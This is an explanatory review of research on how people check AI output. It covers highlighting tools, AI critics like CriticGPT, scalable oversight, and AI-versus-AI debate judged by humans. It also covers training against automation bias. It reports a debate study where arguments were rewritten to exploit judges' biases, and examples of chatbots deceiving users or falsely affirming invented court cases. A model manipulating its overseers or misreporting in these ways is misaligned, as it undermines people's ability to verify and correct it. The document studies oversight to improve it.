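People rated combining the two exercises as the most helpful, but it did not significantly reduce the number of faulty plans they accepted.

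### Inspecting the evidence an AI points to

An AI can also show people where to look without telling them what to conclude. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 56 medical students and doctors, who each examined 24 chest X-rays for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Each X-ray came with a verdict presented as an AI's, and six of these verdicts were wrong. Half the participants could open a card that named the region to inspect and the signs to look for, such as a blunted angle at the bottom of the lung.

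When the verdict was wrong, people with access to the card moved their eyes between the verdict and the image 8.5 times on average, compared with 6.0 times for people without it. They also looked at the image longer, for 5.1 seconds instead of 4.3. Both differences were smaller when the verdict was right, so the card seems to have increased checking mainly where it was needed.

The extra looking did not clearly help. People with access to the card rejected 56.5% of the wrong verdicts, and people without it rejected 51.2%. Each percentage comes from 168 judgements, so a gap of this size could easily be due to chance, and Han and colleagues do not treat it as evidence of better diagnosis. Even a real gap would be little evidence that the card helped people tell right verdicts from wrong ones if they also rejected more of the right ones.

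The same data show why researchers need to assign checking at random. The software recorded whether people zoomed in, inspected part of the image or opened the card. Based on Han and colleagues' percentages, people with access to the card rejected 67% of the wrong verdicts when they did any of these things and 50% when they did not. Without the card, the figures were 60% and 48%. Both gaps are more than twice the 5.3-point difference between the randomly assigned groups. Inspecting the image may have helped, but people may have inspected it because they already doubted the verdict.

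### Reading text with possible errors highlighted

*Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024) describes an early field experiment in which researchers from MIT and the consulting firm Accenture tested whether highlighting helps people find mistakes in generated text. The 140 participants, all research professionals at Accenture, had 70 hours to write two executive summaries using ChatGPT output. One group saw likely errors and omissions highlighted, a second also saw text highlighted as correct, and a third saw no highlighting.

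MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* reports that people without highlighting missed 31% more errors than people with it in the first task, and 10% more in the second. These percentages are relative, so if people with highlighting missed half the errors, people without it would have missed about 66% in the first task and 55% in the second.

The effect on omissions was larger. *With Generative AI, Overconfidence Is a Vice*, another version of the article, reports that people found 17% of the omissions without highlighting and 54% when only likely errors and omissions were highlighted. The group that also saw text marked as correct found 48% and took longer over the task. Highlighting only the likely problems did not significantly increase the time.

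MIT Sloan explains that the tool showed a list, below the output, of any text from the prompt that the output had left out. Readers no longer had to search for omissions and only had to decide whether they mattered.

Highlighting can make readers more likely to miss the errors it doesn't mark, because they may assume that unmarked text is safe. Skitka's students similarly missed events that their automated aid didn't announce. Suppose a reader catches 40% of errors unaided, but with highlighting catches 80% of marked errors and only 10% of unmarked ones. If the tool marks 70% of the errors, the reader catches 59% of all errors, and about two-thirds of the ones they miss are unmarked. If the tool marks only 30%, the reader catches 31% of all errors, fewer than without the tool.

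Chakraborty calls the tool hypothetical, so a working one might mark fewer of the real errors. A tool can also mark correct text as wrong, and readers who trust the marks will then report errors that aren't there. People who had seen the highlighting did not report being more aware of what errors to look for, so they may not catch more errors once it is removed.

### Information that could contradict the suggestion

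These methods differ in whether they can reveal anything that contradicts the suggestion. People who reread an answer, or ask the same chatbot to defend it, mostly get more material from the source they are checking. They may become more suspicious or more trusting without getting much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, as happened when Bo and colleagues highlighted the model's low-probability words. The Accenture tool's list of omissions gave people different information, because it compared the output with the material the output was supposed to cover.

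Critical questions can prompt people to check a source for information the questions don't provide. Ghosh and colleagues also interviewed 12 people as they worked. While answering the questions about the plans, participants often went back to the source documents, including some they had barely looked at before. If this explains the possible benefit of looking for assumptions, telling people to open the source might work just as well.

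Reading an argument for each answer is harder to classify. Both arguments came from the same model, so they weren't independent evidence. But the argument against the model's own answer gave people reasons that its answer would have left out, and those reasons may have suggested questions to ask in the chat.

The freelancers' results show that access to independent evidence isn't enough. They could search the whole web, but they had already read an answer and an argument for it, which probably influenced their searches. The medical participants could see the X-ray throughout but still accepted more than four in ten wrong verdicts. People also have to look for evidence that would be different if the suggestion were wrong, and be able to interpret it.

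None of these experiments compared the methods on the same suggestions, so differences between the tasks could explain much of the pattern. A direct test would give everyone the same answers and the same amount of time. One group would reread each answer, another would research the question after reading the answer, and a third would research it before. Researchers would compare how many wrong answers each group caught and how many right answers it rejected.

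## Checking with help from another AI

Someone who can't find the fault in an AI's answer can ask another AI to look for it. The second AI might criticise the answer, break the question into smaller ones or offer alternatives, and the person then decides what to believe. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) describes a survey by the research company GWI in which UK business leaders reported using one AI to check another's facts. In the same survey, 56% had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that turned out to be wrong or misleading.

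Much of the research comes from scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work is too long or difficult for them to judge unaided. The field relies on the hope that people can recognise a mistake when an AI critic points it out, even if they could not have found it themselves.

### Critiques and co-audit tools

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested whether AI critiques help people find flaws in summaries. They trained a language model to write critiques, then asked paid reviewers to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some reviewers worked alone, while others saw eight of the model's critiques and could adopt, edit or ignore them. Some summaries contained a planted flaw meant to be hard to spot. Reviewers found it 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them.

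The people who had planted the flaws also judged whether each criticism was valid. They judged 71% of criticisms valid from reviewers with help and 73% from reviewers without it. But reviewers with help wrote more criticisms, so the number of invalid ones rose too, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Every summary in this comparison had a flaw, so the results don't show how often critiques would lead people to find fault with a sound summary.

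In 2023, Gordon and colleagues described two co-audit tools for people who ask an AI to write spreadsheet calculations but can't read the code. Both show what the program does and let the user judge whether it is right. One translates the code back into numbered steps. If someone asks for average monthly sales, the tool might show that the program divides the sales column by 12, and the user can see whether that is what they meant. The other, ColDeco, splits a calculation into intermediate columns and groups rows that the program handles the same way, so a group with missing results is easy to notice.

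Gordon and colleagues warn against relying on a language model to audit itself. In one example they cite, a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had supplied were real, and it wrongly answered that they were. They also expect that people will rely too much on a co-audit tool if they don't know how accurate it is or which errors it covers.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model called CriticGPT to review code, mostly using programs in which contractors had planted bugs. Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience then reviewed code, some starting from a draft by CriticGPT. Contractors with a draft wrote more thorough reviews than those working alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. Their reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, but more than reviews by contractors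 working alone. CriticGPT therefore seems to have found most of the extra bugs, while the contractors removed some of its false alarms.

CriticGPT also found problems in answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". Second reviewers who saw its critiques of these answers agreed 24% of the time that it had found a serious problem. Without critiques, second reviewers found a serious problem in only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison exaggerates the benefit, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised.

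### Candidate answers and subtasks

Since then, researchers have tested AI help on a much wider range of questions. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), 416 people recruited online gave 35,613 judgements on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. Many of the questions resembled the work of supervising an AI. For example, people judged whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, and which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred.

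People answered each question alone or with one of two forms of help:

- **Candidate answers.** Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote up to three possible answers, each with a short rationale. People saw them in random order, without the model's confidence in each, and chose one.
- **Subtasks.** Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones and answered each of them several times. If its answers mostly agreed, it filled in the result, which people could edit. They answered the remaining subtasks themselves, and the model either split the unresolved ones further or combined everything into a final answer for them to review.

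Three people answered each question in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the group's answer. The table shows how often that answer was right. The last column is calculated from the other published rates.

| Condition | Model used for comparison | All questions | Model wrong | Model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% | 76% |
| Candidate answers | Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% | 84% |
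| Alone | Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% | 78% |
| Subtasks | Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% | 89% |

People with help were much less likely to be right when the model was wrong, yet their overall accuracy hardly changed. The models were right on nearly two-thirds of the questions, and people's gains on those questions roughly offset their losses on the rest. Per 1,000 questions, people with candidate answers gained about 48 right answers where Sonnet was right and lost about 56 where it was wrong. People with subtasks gained about 73 where Gemini was right and lost about 53 where it was wrong. As in the first section, overall accuracy doesn't show that people corrected a smaller share of the model's errors.

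We can also calculate d' by counting a person's right answer as a catch when the model was wrong, and their wrong answer as a false alarm when the model was right. This gives a d' of 0.16 with candidate answers, compared with 0.38 for people working alone, and 0.45 with subtasks, compared with 0.41. So subtasks mostly made people's answers more like the model's, without making people much better or worse at judging when to differ from it.

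Candidate answers rarely helped people notice when the model's top-ranked answer was wrong, although they were meant to. When Sonnet's top-ranked candidate was wrong but another was right, people who chose a listed candidate picked the right one only 11% of the time on the questions about deception and 16% of the time on the questions about chatbot replies. Both tasks had two options, so people would have done better by choosing at random. They couldn't see the ranking, but the rationales may have revealed which answer the model ranked first.

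In one conversation, a chatbot assumed a user was male in an answer about eating disorders, then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three people who worked alone recognised the deception. In its rationale for the wrong answer, Sonnet stated that the chatbot had been truthful, but in its rationale for the right answer, it wrote only that "one could argue" otherwise. Two of the three people who saw these rationales chose the wrong answer.

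On questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, which left people with little to do. Its help could also lead people to errors that it had not made itself. One question asked for a Danish film director born 24 years after a certain singer and 60 years after a certain producer. Gemini correctly answered Nicolas Winding Refn, but the three people it helped saw only its subtasks. Each started from a different fact that Gemini had filled in and arrived at a different wrong director. The question was also hard for people working alone, and only one of three found Refn.

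### What the comparison leaves open

Shi and colleagues describe their results as observational. They ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning people to them at random, so the groups may have differed in ability or effort. Small differences in accuracy also depended on how the researchers processed the answers. A strict formatting rule initially discarded 25.8% of the unaided answers to the cultural questions but almost none of the answers given with subtasks. This difference accounted for most of the apparent advantage of subtasks on those questions until the researchers corrected the problem.

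The people who worked alone also answered the questions themselves, without seeing an AI's answer. The 36.7% therefore measures how often an independent judgement was right when Sonnet was wrong, not how often people catch an error in an answer they are checking. People who saw only Sonnet's answer, with no alternatives, might have done worse than the 20.6% achieved with candidate answers. The results suggest that assisted judgements correct fewer of a model's errors than independent ones do, but not that AI help makes people worse at checking.

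The help also came from the same models whose errors people were trying to find, with Sonnet writing the candidate answers and Gemini writing the subtasks. On two of the datasets, the models used for comparison could search the web, but the models helping people could not. This may explain why candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26 points on one set of factual questions.

### The case for AI help

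Both forms of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on one dataset of 120 questions about bias and fairness, drawn from legislation and medical sources. On the 58 questions the researchers held out for testing, people got 38% right alone, 69% with candidate answers and 72% with subtasks. This gain occurred where people knew much less than the models. Gemini alone got 72% right and Sonnet 84%, so people would have done at least as well by copying the model that helped them.

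A stronger argument for combining people and AI is that they make different mistakes. Sonnet got 65.3% of the questions right, and people working alone got another 12.7% right that Sonnet had missed. Someone who always knew whether to believe Sonnet or the people would get 78.0% right. When people had candidate answers, they corrected fewer of Sonnet's errors, so someone choosing perfectly between them and Sonnet would get only about 72% right.

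Nobody knows how to select that well. Shi and colleagues tested several automatic rules on 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and sources of answers. Most of the rules used the confidence of the model, the people or both. Even the best rule for each combination, picked with hindsight, averaged 0.3 points below the more accurate of the two sources.

Sonnet's confidence scores were too weak a guide to which of its answers were right. When one right and one wrong answer are picked at random, the right one has the higher stated confidence about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A rule that sends questions to a person when Sonnet's answers are inconsistent would also miss many questions that people got right, because Sonnet gave the same wrong answer to them every time.

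### Judging a debate between two AIs

In a debate, two AIs argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. Advocates hope that lies are harder to defend than to refute. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing one AI argue for an answer assigned at random. But a debater could also win by exploiting the judge's biases.

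*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 369 people, each of whom judged one debate about a detective story. One language model accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each model described the scene, made its case and rebutted the other's. The judges had not read the story, and earned an extra 50 cents if they named the culprit.

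In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known bias and left the other side's text unchanged. They made the arguments longer, filled them with jargon, added logical fallacies or gave more weight to the facts that judges had heard first. Across all four techniques, the rewrites shifted verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. The estimates for the individual techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

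The shift may be larger than ordinary rhetoric would cause, because Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges. They also told the models to use these techniques. A model trained to win debates might discover more effective techniques, or might never use these.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to speaking order. However, the accusing side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, which may have been harder. Together, the two figures suggest that judges were right about half the time, little better than guessing between the two suspects. Since nobody judged the stories without a debate, we can't tell whether the debates helped.

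Of the 242 judges who explained their choice, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on other things, such as a suspect's motive or opportunity. This focus may have protected them from rhetoric. But the judges gave their reasons after deciding, and those who had solved the mystery may have been more likely to mention the clue that solved it. Physical clues may also matter more in detective stories than in other disputes. A proper test would tell randomly chosen judges to look for physical evidence before they decide.

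Recognising a biased argument may help too. The 88 people who correctly identified the rewritten side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. But the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, so some people may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

### When a second AI can help

A second AI helps a person check another AI's output only if the two AIs make different errors and the person can tell which one is right.

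In the study by Shi and colleagues, Sonnet and Gemini often got the same questions wrong. Sonnet was right on 67.0% of the test questions and Gemini on 64.9%, but at least one of them was right on only 74.9%. Gemini was therefore right on just 24% of the questions Sonnet got wrong, compared with about 65% if their errors had been independent. People working alone were about as accurate as Gemini overall, but they were right on 37% of the questions Sonnet got wrong. A less accurate checker can therefore be more useful than a more accurate one that makes the same mistakes as the model it checks.

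Shared errors also make agreement between models poor evidence that an answer is right, as with the second opinions discussed earlier. If these two models always gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong, their agreement would lower the chance that Sonnet was wrong from 33% to only about 31%. The overlap in errors may be smaller on everyday questions, because Shi and colleagues chose questions that models find difficult.

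When the models disagree, the person has to choose between them. Gemini alone was right on 7.9% of the test questions and Sonnet alone on 10.0%. If a person picks the right side in a share t of these disagreements, using Gemini to check Sonnet changes accuracy by

7.9t − 10.0(1 − t) percentage points

A person who chose at random would lose about one point compared with always accepting Sonnet's answer. To gain anything, a person would need to choose correctly more than 56% of the time. Someone who chose correctly 70% of the time would gain about 2.5 points, and someone who always chose correctly would gain only 7.9.

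As with the methods in the previous section, people need evidence that could contradict the answer. An AI critic can provide this evidence by quoting the line of a summary that conflicts with the source, but an alternative answer with a plausible rationale may only give people another argument to weigh. Shi and colleagues cite a study by Jain and colleagues in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence without the AI's verdict.

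A second AI can also make different errors from the first if it has new evidence. McAleese and colleagues note that attempts to have a model correct its own work have succeeded more clearly when the model received extra information. A model that runs the code or opens the cited source may therefore check an answer better than a different model that only rereads it.

A person can still reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Recchia and colleagues point out that most studies of these methods test whether judges recognise a faulty solution, but not whether they find the fault. Their collection includes arguments that are right that a program is faulty but wrong about which part. Someone who believed such an argument would be counted as having caught the error, but would then rewrite working code and leave the bug in place.

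## Whether training makes people better at checking

The evidence on training was already conflicting before chatbots were widely used. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on people working with automated aids and concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". They found this bias in both experts and novices, and found that simple practice does not overcome complacency, the tendency to check a machine too little. Yet in earlier experiments that Manzey worked on, training did help when trainees experienced the machine's failures instead of only hearing that it could fail.

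### Experiencing failures in training

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had 24 engineering students run a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft while doing two smaller tasks. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check all of this by clicking to see tank levels, flow rates and recent readings.

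The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and warned them to cross-check it. Half the students got only this warning. For the other half, the aid also failed to report two of the ten faults during training, and an experimenter told the students how well they had detected the faults. In the 100-minute test, the aid missed two of 14 faults and misdiagnosed the last one.

| Failure of the aid | Error | Students only warned | Students who had experienced missed alarms |
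|---|---|---|---|
| First missed alarm | Did not notice the fault | 80% | 18% |
| Second missed alarm | Did not notice the fault | 22% | 18% |
| False diagnosis | Accepted it | about 74% | about 74% |

Each percentage is based on only about ten students, but the difference at the first missed alarm was significant. By the second, the students who had only been warned did almost as well as the others. They had now experienced a failure too, and in this simulation an unnoticed fault soon pushes the cabin outside its safe limits. People who overlook a wrong figure in a report may never find out, so they have less chance to learn from it.

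Experience with missed alarms did not help with the false diagnosis because every diagnosis during training had been right. The students had learned that the aid could miss a problem, so they looked at the instruments more often when there was no alarm, about 19 times a minute compared with 14. But both groups looked at about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis.

A companion experiment, also with 24 people, found the reverse. Trainees who had received false diagnoses later verified diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not watch the instruments more closely when the aid was silent. Trust had become specific to each function of the aid, which Lee and See consider desirable. But it also means training with one kind of failure may not prepare people for another. A lawyer who has been fooled by invented court cases might afterwards look up every case but still not read the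 real ones to check whether the AI has misunderstood them.

The training made students check more, but there was no sign that it made them better at interpreting what they saw. About a fifth of those who accepted the false diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed to reject it. Bahner and colleagues did not measure how often students rejected correct diagnoses.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, used a similar simulation with 88 students to test whether seeing one false diagnosis makes people less likely to accept another. For half the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. Everyone then received 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a false one. Of the 44 students who had already seen a false diagnosis, 2 accepted it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not.

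So experience can make people much less likely to accept a wrong suggestion. Parasuraman and Manzey are right if "prevented" means eliminated, but not if it means reduced. It is less clear how long the effect lasts:

| Correct diagnoses before the final false one | Accepted it, with an earlier failure | Accepted it, without one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 of 22 | 6 of 22 |
| 20 | 2 of 22 | 3 of 22 |

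We would expect this if the lesson wore off after a long run of correct diagnoses, but the numbers are too small to show that it did. The early failure still had some effect on checking. Over two hours, students who had seen it looked at 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for the others.

More checking would not have helped every student. Of the 11 who accepted the final diagnosis, five had already looked at all the evidence against it, and four of those five seem not to have taken it in.

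### Warnings

A warning takes much less effort to give than an exercise with planted failures. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings in three experiments. Participants classified images of fictitious tissue samples as positive or negative for a disease, depending on whether most of the cells were dark or light. A label above each of the first 60 images gave an AI's verdict. Ten of the labels were wrong, all on images with the same 60:40 mix of colours. Participants then classified 25 more images without the AI.

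The table shows how often people rejected the wrong labels and how often they later made the AI's mistake on images with the same mix. Both are calculated from the published error rates.

| Experiment | What people read about errors | Rejected wrong labels | Made the same mistake without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 175 people | 20% of the AI's recommendations are wrong | 87% | 7% |
| First | 80% of the AI's recommendations are correct | 80% | 13% |
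| First | Nothing | 71% | 19% |
| Second, 198 people | AI systems can be biased and make mistakes | 83% | 14% |
| Second | Nothing | 71% | 28% |
| Third, 243 people | AI systems can be biased and make mistakes | 68% | 15% |
| Third | Nothing | 65% | 24% |

People in every group rejected only 1% to 2% of the correct labels, so the warnings did not simply make them suspicious. But the task was very easy. In the third experiment, another group classified the images without any labels and got 96% right on the mix that the AI got wrong, so anyone who compared the colours could catch nearly all the errors. Where the warnings worked, it was probably because people looked at the image instead of copying the label, not because they got better at judging what they saw.

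The effect was also unreliable. The third experiment used the same warning as the second, but people who had read it did not do significantly better while the AI was on than people who had not. Vicente and Matute argue that the warning helped once the AI was off, because only the unwarned group still differed significantly from people who had never had the AI. This is weak evidence, since the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other.

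Vicente and Matute recommend telling people an AI's error rate rather than its accuracy. People who read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong rejected more wrong labels than people who read that 80% were correct, but the difference was not significant. Only the group that read about the error rate did significantly better than the group that read nothing, and only in the second half of the labelled images.

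In the first experiment, the group that estimated the error rate most accurately also accepted the most wrong labels. These people had read nothing about errors, and they estimated afterwards that 22% of the labels had been wrong. The true figure was 17%, and the other two groups estimated 27% and 35%.

Some of the later images were of a new kind, with equal numbers of dark and light cells, so they had no right answer. In the first two experiments, people who had read warnings about errors were not significantly less likely than the others to classify these images as the biased AI would have. The second and third experiments took less than 15 minutes on average, so they can't show whether a warning works the next day.

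### Teaching people where a model fails

More specific training teaches people which kinds of question an AI tends to get wrong. Mozannar and colleagues (2023) used an algorithm to find these patterns of error and taught them to people. The lessons made people more accurate when they classified images with help from a vision model, but not when they answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) investigated why the lessons did not help people working with the language model.

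They first checked that there was something to teach. A pattern is worth teaching if it covers many of the model's errors and if the model is wrong often enough where the pattern applies. They measured these as

coverage = errors in the group / all the model's errors

error ratio = errors in the group / right answers in the group

Reader E's doubtful group, from the section on calibrated trust, contained 12 right answers and 8 of the 10 errors, so its coverage is 80% and its error ratio is about 0.67. Stringham and colleagues counted a group as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning at least one answer in three was wrong.

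Such groups existed, but a stronger model had fewer. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five, which together covered 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had one, which covered 11.2%, so someone who learned that pattern perfectly would still have no warning of the other 88.8%. Lessons like these may therefore become less useful as models improve, and people need new ones whenever the model changes.

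The lessons in the earlier study were probably also inaccurate. Stringham and colleagues tested how well different methods could rediscover known patterns, on a scale from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). The algorithm by Mozannar and colleagues scored 3.25 at best, and descriptions that score 3 often leave out something important. Giving a language model the list of errors and asking what they had in common often worked better.

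Mozannar and colleagues scored people on whether they got the right answer, so someone who rightly distrusted the AI on a statistics question but couldn't do statistics got no credit. Stringham and colleagues instead asked people whether they would use the AI for each question, and scored how well they anticipated its failures. They recruited 20 people, mostly through their own contacts, because many online participants in a pilot had not understood the task or had not taken it seriously. Participants judged 20 questions, studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses, and judged the same questions again.

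Eighteen of the 20 people improved, and the average gain was significant (p = 0.0009). The lessons came from the earlier study, so better lessons can't explain the different result. People apparently learned something about the model that the old measure didn't detect.

However, there was no control group, and people may do better the second time they see the same questions. The lessons also did harm on some subjects:

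| Subject | Accuracy before the lesson | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Stringham and colleagues think people applied descriptions to the wrong questions. Accuracy also rose from 0% to 63% on questions that matched none of the patterns. People may have inferred that they could use the AI wherever the lesson mentioned no weakness, which would be a risky conclusion to draw from an incomplete list.

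The new measure concerns trust more than checking. Participants saw the questions but not the AI's answers, so they could only judge whether the AI was likely to fail on that kind of question. The published accuracy figures also combine the questions the AI could answer with those it could not, so they do not show whether people got better at telling the two apart or just became more or less willing to use the AI.

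### A workshop for school students

Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues tested a two-hour workshop in a French middle school (*Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, 2026). Students aged about 13 to 15 learned how language models produce text and why they make mistakes. They then practised in small groups, predicting whether a prompt would get a good answer, trying it, evaluating the result and revising the prompt. None of the practice tasks came from the later test.

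Two days later, the students solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, which the student could use or replace. Three of the six prompts left out information that the chatbot needed. The final sample contained 76 students who had attended the workshop and 40 who had not.

| Measure | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced an incomplete prompt | 48.5% | 33.3% |
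| Replaced a complete prompt | 25.6% | 20.8% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average score for final answers, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Workshop students replaced significantly more of the incomplete prompts than the other students did, and the difference for complete prompts was not significant. This is weak evidence that workshop students were better at telling incomplete prompts from complete ones. Their average d', which measures that ability, was 0.53, compared with 0.28 for the others, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.15).

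The workshop may have helped students correct faults more than it helped them find faults. When students without the workshop replaced a complete prompt, their final answers were about 4 points worse than when they used it. Workshop students' answers were no worse when they replaced one, perhaps because they wrote better prompts of their own. Workshop students' follow-up questions were also associated with better answers, but other students' were not.

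The students also judged whether the chatbot's answers were correct. Incomplete prompts tended to produce poor answers, and workshop students' judgements reflected this difference more strongly. This is the study's closest measure of how well students check an answer. But Clerc and colleagues analysed only cases where the student had used the suggested prompt. Workshop students had replaced more of the incomplete prompts, so the two groups were not judging comparable sets of answers.

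The researchers assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed in science ability from the start. Another 27 students attended the workshop but missed the test. The results suggest that the habits carried over to unfamiliar problems, at least for two days. They don't show whether students would catch a false statement in a fluent answer, because the workshop did not cover checking facts against other sources. An earlier school study by Puppart and Aru, which Clerc and colleagues cite, found that a short course in AI literacy did not reduce overreliance on ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations.

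### Practice with known errors

The spacecraft experiments suggest that people learn from failures they discover. A teacher can arrange such discoveries by using material with known errors. *Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) proposes a version of this for science courses, using pairs of cases that differ in only one fact. One case is sound, with an answer the teacher has verified, and the other contains a planted error.

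The learner gives each case to a chatbot in a separate conversation. They first ask for an ordinary evaluation, then say that a teaching assistant thinks something is wrong, and finally ask the chatbot to go through the data line by line. Afterwards they record what the chatbot found and redo the calculation by hand.

Lavinda demonstrated the method on a laboratory synthesis of adipic acid, with one sound case and five faulty ones. ChatGPT detected three of the five errors at first, and all five when told of the teaching assistant's doubts. No learners took part, so these figures measure only how well the chatbot detects errors and provide no evidence that the exercise improves anyone's checking.

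One faulty case listed 2.75 litres of a starting material instead of 2.75 millilitres. ChatGPT used the figure, rearranged the calculation to fit it and reported a plausible yield of 51.2%. It later identified the unit error but still gave the yield as 51.2% for the correct amount. A learner who redid the calculation would find that the yield was about 55.5%.

Cases without faults are just as important for training. When ChatGPT was told that the teaching assistant suspected a problem, it raised speculative doubts about the faultless data too. Learners who practised only on faulty cases could get full marks by finding fault with everything.

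Learners who make the faulty case themselves, as Lavinda suggests, already know where the error is, so they practise explaining and correcting it but not noticing it. A teacher could instead hand out sound and faulty cases without saying which is which. The faulty cases would have to contain many kinds of error, since students who had experienced only missed alarms were no better at catching a false diagnosis.

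*Artificial Intelligence–Powered Answers to Questions in Genomic Medicine* describes an exercise in which new medical students critique ten sets of ChatGPT output that their teachers have already examined. The students compare their critiques in small groups, and each receives feedback on the references they used. Feedback may matter as much as practice, since pay and feedback together doubled the rate at which people caught errors in Shaw and Nave's experiments.

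### Training in medicine

According to *How to Teach Generative Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Medical Education*, medical schools still rarely teach students to check an AI's output against clinical guidelines or the original research, and most existing teaching explains AI without having students question it in realistic clinical work. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot that tried to add practice by combining diagnostic exercises using a chatbot with a lecture on what AI can and can't do.

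Two studies might seem to show that training doctors to check AI fails, but neither one tested that.

The first is a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, its 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on how language models work, how to spot their errors and how to maintain independent judgement. They then diagnosed six cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. Half the doctors received only correct suggestions. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases. Average diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the group with only correct suggestions and 73.3% in the group with planted errors.

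The averages differ by 11.6 percentage points, but AI-Rx reports a reduction of 14 points, perhaps after a statistical adjustment. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered accuracy on those cases by about 23 points.

AI-Rx concludes that formal training in AI literacy "doesn't prevent automation bias". The trial shows that trained doctors can still be misled, but all the doctors had received the training, so we can't tell whether untrained doctors would have done worse. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, has the same limitation, because all 72 of its doctors had AI training.

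The other study, *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful for evaluating AI outputs?* (Waldock, Lam and colleagues, 2025), was a survey of 148 final-year students. They judged GPT-3.5's answers to ten clinical scenarios, and five of the answers were wrong. For the median scenario, 56% of the students judged the answer correctly. The students also reported which parts of their earlier education had helped them judge the answers, but the study did not compare students with and without training in checking AI.

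The 56% figure covers right and wrong answers together, so it is not the share of errors that students caught. A student who accepted all ten answers would have scored 50%.

### How long an effect has to last

Training takes time, so its value depends on how many extra errors people catch before the effect fades. In the original example from the section on costs, 5% of answers are wrong, an uncaught error costs $200 and a check catches 60% of errors. If training raised the catch rate to 70%, each check would be worth 0.05 × 0.1 × $200 = $1 more. Twenty hours of training would cost $1,200 for someone whose time costs $60 an hour. A person who checks ten answers every working day would need about six months to recover that.

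Nobody has yet shown an effect that lasts nearly that long. The school workshop still had an effect after two days, and the students who saw an early false diagnosis checked more for two hours.

The calculation also assumes that people catch more errors without raising more false alarms. Suppose the training also made them flag an extra 5% of the correct answers, at $20 per false alarm. The extra false alarms would cost 0.95 × 0.05 × $20 = $0.95 per check and use up almost the whole gain. The person would then have to check 24,000 answers before the training paid for itself.
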